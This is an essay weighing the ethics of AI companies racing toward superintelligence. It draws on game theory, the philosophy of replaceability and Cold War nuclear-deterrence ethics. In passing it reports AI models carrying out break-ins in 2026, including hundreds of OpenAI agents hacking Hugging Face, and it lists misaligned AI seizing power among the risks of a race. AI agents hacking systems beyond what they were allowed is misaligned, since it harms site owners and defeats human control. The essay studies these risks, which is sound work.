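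Trust matters as much as visibility in their model. Each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. When this suspicion is strong enough, every possible outcome between rational firms is a race to ruin. That's awkward for anyone who defends racing by saying that the others will never stop, because spreading this belief helps to make it true. (More visibility can even backfire at middling levels of trust, since each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than go first.)

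In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and start again. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate, and that the risk depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of that research. If being ahead isn't very dangerous, the firms always race. If it is very dangerous, racing at full speed is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety research is. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. These firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so firms that cared about everyone else would have more reason to hold back. Keeping pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts.

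People seem to behave roughly as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk to the person who chose it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Appetite for risk didn't fully explain who chose the unsafe option. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. The volunteers weren't running trillion-dollar companies, but they were gambling with their own winnings. An AI developer would put most of the risk on other people, which ought to make the temptation stronger.

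### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither defected. If the AI race is like that, a careful developer has little reason to worry about the sum above. Its rivals will race as fast as they can anyway, so its entry can't provoke them to go faster, and it can't undermine an agreement that nobody would have kept.

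*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that this is the wrong game. Let *W* be the value of winning with a superintelligence that does what its makers want, let *D* be the cost of losing control, and let *p* be the chance that whoever builds it loses control. If the other side pauses, pausing too is worth zero and building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. Pausing is therefore better whenever

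p > W / (W + D)

If the other side builds, building is still better because it gives some chance of winning. This is a stag hunt. Two hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter who expects to be abandoned does better chasing a rabbit. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both chase rabbits.

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint makes sense once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%, and Amodei and Musk have both given estimates at least that high. The essay responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who claimed that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. By this formula, 50% is the right threshold only if human extinction is no worse than victory is good.

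I don't think many people believe that on reflection, but a few powerful ones might act as if they did. One reader of the essay pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

Whether a leader will pause also depends on how dangerous they believe AI is. A leader who puts the chance of losing control at 1% is below the threshold and will want to build even if the other side pauses. President Trump, who has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", doesn't seem to see AI as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does.

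Even *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) leaves room for stable restraint if the danger is great enough. So whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the players think AI is. People who argue for racing start from the premise that AI may be catastrophic, which puts them closer to the stag hunt than most people. They can still say they expect the other side to race, which in a stag hunt is a good reason to race. But then their own racing gives the other side the same reason, and *b*₁ goes up.

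### The academic case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in anybody's interest, including the likely winner's. They grant their opponents that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate the world, that it matters a great deal who the owner is, and that others are racing. But they list five ways a race could go wrong. Misaligned AI could seize power. Whoever controls an obedient AI could use it to seize power. A frightened rival could start a war to stop the project. Rapid changes could accumulate until society breaks down. And people could gradually hand over control to AIs that each behave well.

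These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one still leaves the other four. Better training and testing mostly reduce the first danger, and good safeguards help with some kinds of misuse, but these measures do very little to prevent a preventive war or a gradual surrender of control. A careful developer's advantage over its rivals may therefore be much smaller in total risk than in the risk it studies.

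The two philosophers also report a good argument on the other side, that slowing AI down would slow safety research as well, because alignment researchers may need highly capable models to study and to help them with the research. This is a real reason for a safety-minded company to work near the frontier, but a weaker reason to push the frontier forward, since researchers could also learn more from extra time with the models they already have.

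Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race for superintelligence are also reasons not to race. A country would race because it expects superintelligence to be a weapon that could overpower any army, but losing control of that weapon could destroy the country that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, which is also when control would be hardest. If the country did keep control, a few people at home would hold more power than any democracy could check. They conclude that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

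The argument works well against a government that believes all of this, but less well against one that believes in the weapon and not in the loss of control. Such governments surely exist. Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which looks doubtful now that the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public.

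Writing for scholars of international relations, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three risks in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The first is that the United States races and loses. The second is war, because a race encourages militaries to automate decisions, perhaps even nuclear ones, and because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side could enter a crisis thinking it was ahead. The third, which older arms races didn't have, is that AI ends up in charge.

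Their most important claim is that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that's right, an American race could create the competitor it is supposed to beat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already conceded that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think that certainty is implausible and that each side can influence what the other does. Beijing could change its mind quickly and quietly, which is a good reason to watch China closely and be ready to speed up, but it doesn't show that the United States should race before China does.

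### Have rivals copied Anthropic's caution?

The best evidence that a careful competitor lowers the total risk is that other companies have copied some of Anthropic's practices. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The timing fits Amodei's "race to the top". But outside evaluators had been promoting the idea, and governments were asking companies for such policies, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

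After the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training. Fortune (2026) described them as competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. When Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development in September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. This supports the view that a careful company can make an agreement more likely, but only weakly until somebody signs one, since a company gives up nothing by saying that everyone should slow down.

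Copying can also weaken safeguards. As Brundage noted, the leading companies wrote policies that let them relax theirs if others did. A practice can also spread through the whole industry without being good enough. *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, December 2025) reported on a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The index's expert panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta fell far short of emerging global standards, and that no company had a robust strategy for controlling superintelligence. Anthropic's risk, *a* in the sum, may be lower than its rivals' and still be high.

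Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) makes much the same point. He credits the company with bold stands, some of which hurt the company, and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate. He thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

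### Has it sped up the field?

Anthropic used to worry openly about accelerating the field. It trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but didn't begin releasing it to the public until the gap with publicly available systems had narrowed. At the time, some people understood its policy as staying near the front without leading. Four years later it is one of the two leaders, and Amodei concedes that leading accelerates the field.

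The longer history isn't encouraging either. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a more careful competitor to Google, partly because they worried about Google's lead in AI. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 then made Google rush to catch up. By that time, some of OpenAI's staff had left to found Anthropic as a more careful competitor to OpenAI. Each group may have been right about the one before it, but three companies are now racing at the frontier where there might have been one.

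A defender can reply that OpenAI and Google would be racing each other today even if Anthropic had never existed, so a third company may have added only a little speed. Nobody can test this. The disagreement is about what OpenAI would do without Anthropic close behind it. In Armstrong's model, OpenAI would use its bigger lead to be safer, but a lead only gives a company time to be careful, and the company still has to want to use it that way. Someone who thinks OpenAI would use the time to pursue profits instead will put *b*₀ nearly as high as *b*₁, which makes Anthropic's entry look much better.

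CA23 lists other points in Anthropic's favour. Its models are less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's, and its commercial success gives it influence over policy. It also has one of the very few fully laid-out plans for getting through the arrival of superintelligence, and that plan might be the best available if the risk of misalignment turned out to be negligible. That condition weakens the point, because the risk of misalignment is the main reason for wanting a careful company in the race.

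A careful company's influence can also raise the risk as well as lower it. A company with a financial stake in the rules can push for weaker ones than an outsider would, even if it means well. Mowshowitz judged a leaked Anthropic draft of an AI bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### How long a lead could it spend?

Much of the case for a careful leader depends on what it would do at the end of the race. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will pause for alignment research, then gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else. CA23's forecast of a lead of less than a month fits the public scores. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) put the two companies level in late November, at 174 each on a measure of model quality. Public scores exclude unreleased systems, so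 the true gap could be larger, in either company's favor.

Fudenberg and Koh's second model gives a rough idea of how much a one-month lead helps. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as AI capabilities do at full speed, and the best systems are a year's progress ahead of what anyone knows how to make safe. The leader would have to pause for two years to let safety catch up. With a one-month lead, it could pause for one month, a twenty-fourth of the time needed, before its rival drew level.

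Supporters of the plan can answer that the leader would have powerful AI doing the research, so a month might achieve what now takes years. That is possible, but the AI would have to make such rapid progress on the question of whether it can itself be trusted, and people would have only a few weeks to check the results. If the rival also agreed to pause, they could take as long as they needed, and the leader would no longer need its lead.

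## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

Suppose a careful developer's entry really does lower the total risk, from 20% to 16% as in the example above. The developer is still building something that it thinks has a real chance of killing everyone. Its usual defence is replaceability, the claim that an act makes little difference because someone else would have done it. People used this defence long before AI, often for making weapons, and it tends to run together three claims:

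1. My act causes no extra harm, since the same harm would have happened without me.
2. My act is the lesser evil, since something worse would have happened without me.
3. I am not responsible for the harm, since I only did what someone else was about to do.

A developer can't claim both that it makes no difference and that it makes things better. If a rival would have built the same system on the same day, the developer's care has achieved nothing. A developer whose care does improve the outcome must also answer for anything it makes worse, such as by speeding up the race. Even if one of the two claims is true, the developer may still be responsible for the harm its system does. A hired killer is still a murderer if another hired killer would have shot the same man a minute later.

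### George's job offer

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of this kind for his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but says the research will go on whether or not George joins. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster, which is partly why the older man wants George to take it.

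Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, so they would tell George to take the job. Williams disagrees, because he thinks each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. He rejects what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons, and Williams thinks it is absurd to expect him to drop that commitment because another chemist's plans change which choice produces the most well-being. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's convictions and actions.

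Williams pairs George with Jim, a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one of them himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill them all. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right in this case that Jim should shoot, though he denies that it's obvious. He also insists that if Jim refuses, Pedro does the killing, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim “you leave me with no alternative”.

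The stakes in building AI are closer to those in Jim's case than in George's. The person Jim shoots would have died anyway, and everyone the careful developer endangers would be in more danger if it didn't build. In a world of 8 billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by four percentage points saves 320 million lives on average. Refusing to build just to avoid doing wrong oneself looks rather self-indulgent by comparison. Williams admits that this charge is powerful, but he thinks it is only an invitation to view one's scruples as a utilitarian would, and doesn't prove that anyone should.

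But Jim arrived in the square by accident, and he can leave after one shot. Williams warned that such examples leave out how people got into their situation and rule out other options. AI companies chose to enter the race, and some of their leaders helped start it. They also have options besides building and quitting, such as the trial pause Irving proposes. And the townspeople begged Jim to accept the captain's offer, while nobody has asked the public about AI.

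The two cases also show a problem with the claim that a developer isn't responsible for building what a rival would have built anyway. The argument for racing relies on negative responsibility, the idea that if we stay out and a careless rival destroys the world, we are to blame for not preventing it. Anyone who accepts that must also accept full responsibility for a disaster they cause themselves. On Williams's view, a developer is mainly responsible for what it builds, and much less so for what its rivals build. A utilitarian would hold it responsible for both. Neither view supports blaming a developer for failing to prevent a rival's disaster while excusing it for causing its own.

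### Bandits, torturers and arms dealers

Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). The essay opens with a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country didn't do this research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. Glover observes that people defended British arms sales to apartheid South Africa in the same way, and that a hired assassin could use the same excuse.

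Some people who say they make no difference mean that they make only a tiny one. Glover answers them with a story, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells. A hundred hungry bandits raid a village, and each one steals a villager's lunch. The next week they have qualms, but they notice that each lunch is a hundred baked beans and that nobody can tell a hundred beans from ninety-nine. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They leave pleased, believing they have done no harm, but the villagers are as hungry as before. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's harm as a fraction of the whole, not as zero. He calls this the Principle of Divisibility.

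In Derek Parfit's harsher version, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), each of a thousand torturers presses a button that turns up the instruments attached to a thousand victims by one notch. The victims end up in severe pain, though no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Most people think these torturers act as badly as if each had tortured one victim from start to finish.

A small share of an enormous harm can still be a very large harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 employees together add one percentage point to the risk of human extinction. That is 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 per employee.

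This doesn't fully answer someone who really is replaceable, though. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans between them, but if another bandit is waiting to take his place, they keep none. Shelly Kagan (2011) describes a general form of the puzzle, in which many people together do harm but no individual seems to change the outcome, whatever the others do. He answers that each person still has some chance of changing it. One resignation probably won't delay a new model, but if enough researchers leave, the company will have to postpone it, and nobody knows in advance which resignation will force the delay.

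Glover also considers spirals, in which one person's act influences what other people do. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, someone else could presumably do his old job, but nobody else was about to make his public statement. Benton, who had left the company's safety team two weeks earlier, wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to explain his own decision sooner.

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is also weak when arms dealers use it. Sellers are often not perfectly replaceable, so a buyer who has to go to its second choice may pay more, wait longer or get worse weapons. Even a perfectly replaceable seller takes part in what the buyer does with the weapons, and keeps the money. If ten companies are all willing to arm a massacre, each can say that the other nine would have done it. If that excused them, nobody who supplied the weapons would be to blame.

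Some arms sales can be justified without the excuse that someone else would make them anyway. In the reply to Buterin that Pace quotes, Alexander says he wouldn't ask good arms manufacturers to refuse to supply Ukraine. Someone who agrees with him probably thinks Ukraine has a right to defend itself, whether or not other companies would sell to it. If no other company would, the case for selling would be even stronger. So a useful test of any project is whether it would still be justified if nobody else were willing to do it. Amodei thinks AI passes this test because of its benefits. Joe Carlsmith, who works for him, disagrees about superintelligence, at least for now.

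### Should careful people work at AI companies?

Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, where he led a research team on AI's likely effects. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives the technology a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and says that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everybody. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the danger, in his view, so the only viable reason to try is that someone else might do it anyway. (He adds that there are bad versions of this reason too, such as “I want to be part of the action”.)

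This is an unusually honest lesser-evil argument. Carlsmith says Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He doesn't claim that the company makes no difference, and he doesn't disown the results. He still thinks it probably does more good than harm, because it can study frightening behaviour in the most capable models, set a good example to other companies, share its safety research and support regulation. When he imagines the industry without Anthropic, he feels worse.

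He acknowledges the main weakness of that thought experiment, that it must also account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. They might be doing safety research at universities, writing regulations, or making OpenAI's models more capable. He is also wary of any argument that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. That is a big concession, because the company's good deeds matter most when they are expensive.

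Carlsmith doesn't think his choice to work at Anthropic depends on whether the company is good for the world overall. Employees normally strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. But a particular person's work there can still do good. This argument is reasonable for someone who studies how models go wrong and could persuade the company to hold a model back. It is much less convincing for someone whose job is to make the next model more capable.

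In his October 2026 letter urging safety-minded researchers to leave, Bengio is suspicious of this reasoning because he once reasoned in a similar way. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings, believing what he needed to believe to carry on with work he loved. Replaceability is a tempting excuse because it also lets people keep their jobs. He also thinks the companies' safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because safety work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model.

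Bengio also offers these researchers somewhere to go. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million to its work. He is recruiting, so he has an interest in people taking his advice. But his offer helps to show that being replaceable can be a reason to leave. If someone equally good would replace a researcher who quits, the company's safety work loses almost nothing, and the world gains whatever that researcher does next. Only people who are hard to replace have a strong reason to stay. Carlsmith largely agrees that researchers should compare staying with what they could do elsewhere, since much of his own doubt is about whether he could do more good by leaving.

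Mowshowitz starts from a presumption: "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He thinks anyone who carries on needs a very good reason. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever good might come of them. Mowshowitz isn't a deontologist, but he agrees that building such a thing looks rather evil by their standards.

He doesn't treat the presumption as absolute. He accepts Alexander's view that a global pause is unlikely and that much of the hope lies in managing without one, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world should prepare for both possibilities, but it doesn't follow that each person or company should. Although he isn't certain, he expects reasonable calls to stop building to help even if no pause comes.

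Replaceability alone can't overcome a presumption like that, because it is far too easy to claim. A developer would have a much better reason if it could show that its system would be far safer than the one it displaced, and that it had tried hard to get everyone to stop. Developers who meet both conditions deserve a fair hearing, but those who don't can make the same claims.

### Can every racer call itself the careful one?

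A central point in Vitalik Buterin's case against Plan C is that every racer can claim to be the careful one. He thinks its supporters reason just as the jingoists do: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should get there first. He appeals to the golden rule and to Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, and a principle that allows one sincere company to race allows all of them to.

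Buterin takes much of this from Alexander's own earlier essay, "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", which distinguishes asymmetric weapons from symmetric ones. Asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, work better for people who are right, while symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for anyone. Racing to build AI is symmetric because money, chips, clever engineers and a reputation for being careful, deserved or not, help a careless company as much as a careful one.

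The objection applies even if everyone is honest. Buterin points out that in many conflicts both sides sincerely believe they are right and make sacrifices for that belief. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also thinks Plan C could make the safety-focused companies distrust one another, which would make it harder for them to agree on the pause the plan requires.

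Williams considered a related worry, that other people might follow George's example. He dismissed it because George was an obscure young man whom nobody was watching. But rivals, investors and governments watch a leading AI company closely. Williams noted that people often follow precedents out of confusion, copying an act without noticing that their own circumstances are different. A careless developer can easily adopt a careful one's excuse for building dangerous AI without taking the same precautions.

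Carlsmith has a partial reply. He considers the view that a company should follow whatever policy it would want every racer to follow, which would presumably be not to race. He objects that some racers plan to continue whatever anyone else does, so no one's example will influence them. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks one company's restraint would spread to all the others. But some racers may be open to influence, and they will find it harder to stop while the most careful company keeps going. It also matters a lot how close behind the stubborn racers are.

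A better answer is that a rule can depend on facts that are true of only some people. Anyone can claim to be a surgeon, but we let people operate only if they have passed the exams. Similarly, a rule for AI could let a developer build if there is good evidence that it is more careful than whoever would otherwise win.

This breaks the symmetry, but it permits much less racing than one might expect. Imagine five developers, equally likely to win, whose systems would carry risks of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. If we ignore their effects on each other's behaviour, a developer lowers the total risk only if its own risk is below the average of the rest. The developers at 10% and 15% lower it, the one at 20% makes no difference, and the ones at 25% and 30% should leave. The developer at 20% is then the most dangerous of the three that remain, so it should leave too, followed by the one at 15%. If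 everyone followed the rule honestly, only the safest developer would be left, and it would have no rivals to justify hurrying.

Real developers won't drop out so readily, and as long as the worst ones stay, the better ones keep their excuse. Even then, the excuse covers only two of the five. It also requires developers to know their place in the ranking, and the available evidence isn't very good. Benton thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, so the difference may not show greater care. Anthropic's record on promises is also mixed. Carlsmith says the company took costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier forward, and he takes this as a sign that its reluctance was real, but that reluctance didn't last.

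Developers also have a financial interest in the answer. In the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, several people pressed Carlsmith about accepting shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and worse for the leadership, who have the most shares and the most influence. He decided to accept the shares for now. Another employee replied that the money hardly affected his own judgement and that his social surroundings probably biased him more. Either bias is a reason to have a developer's claim to be more careful than its rivals judged by an outsider with nothing to gain.

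Even an honest outside judge would struggle to predict how a developer will behave when it has the most to lose by stopping. The same comments quote an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody could tell, his decision would depend largely on what a pause would achieve, including whether other companies would stop too. That is a sensible way to decide, but it means a careful company might keep going if the others did.

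## On what conditions was nuclear deterrence accepted?

The nuclear powers also kept building nuclear weapons because others did. During the Cold War, many moralists took a position of conditional acceptance, judging this practice tolerable only while stated conditions were met. Catholic leaders wrote the best-known version of this position, and its exact wording affects how much of it a builder of dangerous AI can use.

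### The Pope's message and the bishops' conditions

Pope John Paul II conditionally accepted nuclear deterrence in his *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, which a Vatican cardinal read out at a United Nations special session on disarmament on 11 June 1982. He judged that “in current conditions” deterrence “based on balance” could still be morally acceptable, “certainly not as an end in itself but as a step” toward progressive disarmament. He added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum, because it always carried a real danger of explosion.

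This approval is very guarded. It depends on current conditions, which can change, and it accepts deterrence only as a step, which means other steps must follow. It also requires "balance", which excludes a country that is trying to pull ahead. Earlier in the message, the Pope warned that a search for balance easily turns into a search for superiority. He quoted his predecessor Paul VI, who thought each side would want a margin of superiority "for fear of being left at a disadvantage", a description that fits the AI race fairly well.

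The American bishops had to work out what this meant for a country that owned the weapons. They did so in the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a long pastoral letter. Government officials told them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. But the bishops also learned that the American war plan listed 60 military targets inside Moscow alone, and officials admitted that a large exchange aimed only at military targets would kill almost as many people as an attack on cities. The bishops weighed this danger against the need to protect the freedom and independence of nations. They settled on a “strictly conditioned moral acceptance” of deterrence, with three conditions:

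1. **Purpose.** If deterrence exists only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, then it is unacceptable to plan for a long nuclear war or for “prevailing” in one.
2. **Sufficiency.** Enough to deter is enough, and “the quest for nuclear superiority must be rejected”.
3. **Disarmament.** Deterrence should be a step toward progressive disarmament, so governments must judge each new weapon or change of doctrine by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely.

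Summaries often make the purpose condition sound stricter than it was. *Waiting for Armageddon*, an essay on the theology of deterrence, states it as a rule that nuclear weapons are permitted solely to deter. The bishops phrased the condition with an "if", and elsewhere in the letter they also accepted deterring other actions that could lead directly to a nuclear exchange. The disarmament condition is the most demanding because it applies to every upgrade, not just to the arsenal as a whole.

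The bishops also applied their conditions to real policies. They opposed weapons that were easy to destroy on the ground but could quickly destroy the other side's missiles, because such weapons are mainly useful to whoever fires first. They supported a verifiable halt by both sides to testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons, but not unilateral disarmament. They told readers that these specific judgements, unlike the moral principles behind them, did not bind anyone's conscience.

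### Secular versions from Nye and Sagan

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had been in charge of non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, reached a similar position without the theology. Doyle (2010), in *Reviving Nuclear Ethics*, lists the five maxims from Nye's 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics*:

- Self-defence is a just but limited cause.
- Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
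- Minimise harm to innocent people.
- Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
- Reduce reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

Almost four decades later, *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023) keeps all five. Nye thinks the central difficulty hasn't changed. A weapon deters only if there is some prospect that its owner will use it, but the easier it is to use, the greater the danger that somebody will. He is wary of nuclear superiority, which he thinks may strengthen deterrence but also provokes the other side. The Cuban missile crisis supports his caution. The United States had a massive nuclear advantage in 1962, yet even a slight prospect of nuclear war deterred President Kennedy, who quietly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

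Nye accepts that some risk will remain, provided that it keeps shrinking. He borrows a calculation from the physicist Richard Garwin. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year, and each year's chance is 80% of the previous year's. The total for all time is then roughly

1% + 0.8% + 0.64% + … = 1% / (1 − 0.8) = 5%

A steady 1% a year, by contrast, would add up to about 63% over a century. So whether the yearly risk is rising or falling can matter more than its present size. This weakens the case for racing, because AI systems become more powerful every year, and the yearly risk rises unless safety improves at least as fast. A risk that started at 1% and grew by a fifth each year would total about 23% within ten years.

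Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, endorses Nye's practical steps but adds five principles that set firmer limits. Nuclear states should aim at an enemy's forces and leaders instead of its population, and never plan to use a nuclear weapon on a target that conventional weapons could destroy. They should refuse to attack civilians, even in reprisal. They should stop hinting at nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks or biological attacks and build defences against those attacks instead. Finally, they should work in good faith toward disarmament. Sagan is surprised that Nye doesn't argue harder for disarmament, since he thinks relying on deterrence is like walking across thin ice, which could still break even though it has held so far.

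Sagan calls the rule about conventional weapons the “nuclear necessity principle”. It adds to the bishops' three conditions the question of whether a less terrible weapon would do the same job.

### Too lenient or too strict?

Many Christians thought the Catholic bishops had been too lenient with governments. In 1986 the United Methodist bishops declared that deterrence should no longer have the churches' blessing, even “as a temporary warrant” (quoted in Sojourners' *'Evangelists Of Shalom'*). The reason given in an earlier draft, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics*, was that unrelenting escalation had undermined any moral case for deterrence, and that the policy had become a “dogmatic license for perpetual hostility”. Governments could accept the approval and ignore its conditions. The Catholic bishops conceded in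 their letter that some people might misuse even a conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons, and they called for continual public scrutiny of what the government does. The Vatican eventually withdrew its acceptance, and in 2017 Pope Francis condemned the mere possession of nuclear weapons.

Strategists made the opposite complaint, that the conditions would constrain the side under threat. Colin Gray, an American nuclear strategist, responded to the letter's second draft in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Catholic Bishops* (Gray, 1983). He thought that with an opponent like the Soviet Union “it is folly not to race energetically”. He wanted the West to have superior forces because the United States had to protect distant allies that the Soviet Union could reach much more easily. He also thought a democracy was easier to intimidate, because its frightened public has a say in policy.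 Without an advantage, he argued, the United States would lack the leverage to negotiate any disarmament.

Gray's best point is that the bishops made their acceptance of deterrence depend on disarmament, which needs the other side's cooperation. A scrupulous country could then lose its permission to deter because its enemy refused to negotiate. But the test in the final letter is whether each new weapon makes disarmament more or less likely, and a country can pass that test even if its enemy refuses to negotiate. Gray also thought disarmament was impossible without a political revolution in East-West relations. He may have been right, but that revolution came within a decade. Nye puts the world's warheads at about 13,000 in 2023, down from some 50,000 at the Cold War peak.

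A more sympathetic critic, the British defence official Michael Quinlan, accepted deterrence but not the bishops' version of it. Quinlan (1987), in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, read them as allowing a country to own nuclear weapons but never to use them. He argued that if deterrence failed, the West would then have to accept defeat, and using nuclear weapons would be a “one-sided option available only to the unscrupulous”. He also acknowledged that every position on nuclear weapons faces objections that would normally be fatal. A critic of one position therefore has to show that another is less bad. Likewise, showing that either racing to build AI or pausing is dangerous doesn't settle which to choose.

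Gray's complaint has already reappeared in the AI debate. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Leavy sided with President Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins (*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, 2026).

### The conditions restated for AI

If a company or government wanted the kind of acceptance that the bishops gave to deterrence, it would have to meet something like these conditions:

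| Condition | For AI | What would meet it | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build frontier AI only to keep others from using theirs to attack or dominate | Using it to fix software flaws, detect new pathogens and protect weapons from sabotage | Planning to overpower rivals with superintelligence |
| Sufficiency | Build no more capability than that purpose needs | Saying in advance how much is enough, and stopping there | Trying to get as far ahead as possible |
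| Disarmament | Judge each new model or policy by whether it makes a shared halt more or less likely | Making training runs easy for rivals to verify | Secret projects that give rivals a reason to hurry |

The purpose condition is hard for any company to meet, because companies build most of their models for paying customers. A developer that also hopes to make money or cure diseases can cite deterrence to justify only the part of its work that protects people from somebody else's AI. A plan to win the race and then take a decisive step that ends everyone else's chances fails the condition entirely, since it is very close to planning to "prevail".

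Sagan's necessity principle would restrict the permitted work further. If existing models can find the flaws in a power grid's software, the threat of foreign hackers doesn't justify training a new model that might escape its makers' control. A developer could reply that only the most capable model can find the flaws that a rival's most capable model would exploit. That may be true, and it would justify building such a model and lending it to the people who defend the grid, but it wouldn't obviously justify selling it to everyone.

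The disarmament condition requires guessing how rivals will react, and they may not interpret a gesture as it was meant. Several of Amodei's competitors publicly supported his September essay, and Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated their statements as new commitments. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in China's state-run newspaper Global Times, called the same statements a bid to maintain market dominance that risked confrontation. The newspaper has its own reasons to say so, but it also pointed out that the companies were still speeding up their work on computing power and new models. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American slowdown would surely notice that too.

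The bishops suggested that one side test a rival's intentions by taking a limited step for a fixed period and inviting the rival to take a comparable one. If the rival does not, the first side is free to reverse its step. Irving's trial pause for AI companies works in much the same way.

### Does only a lead protect in AI?

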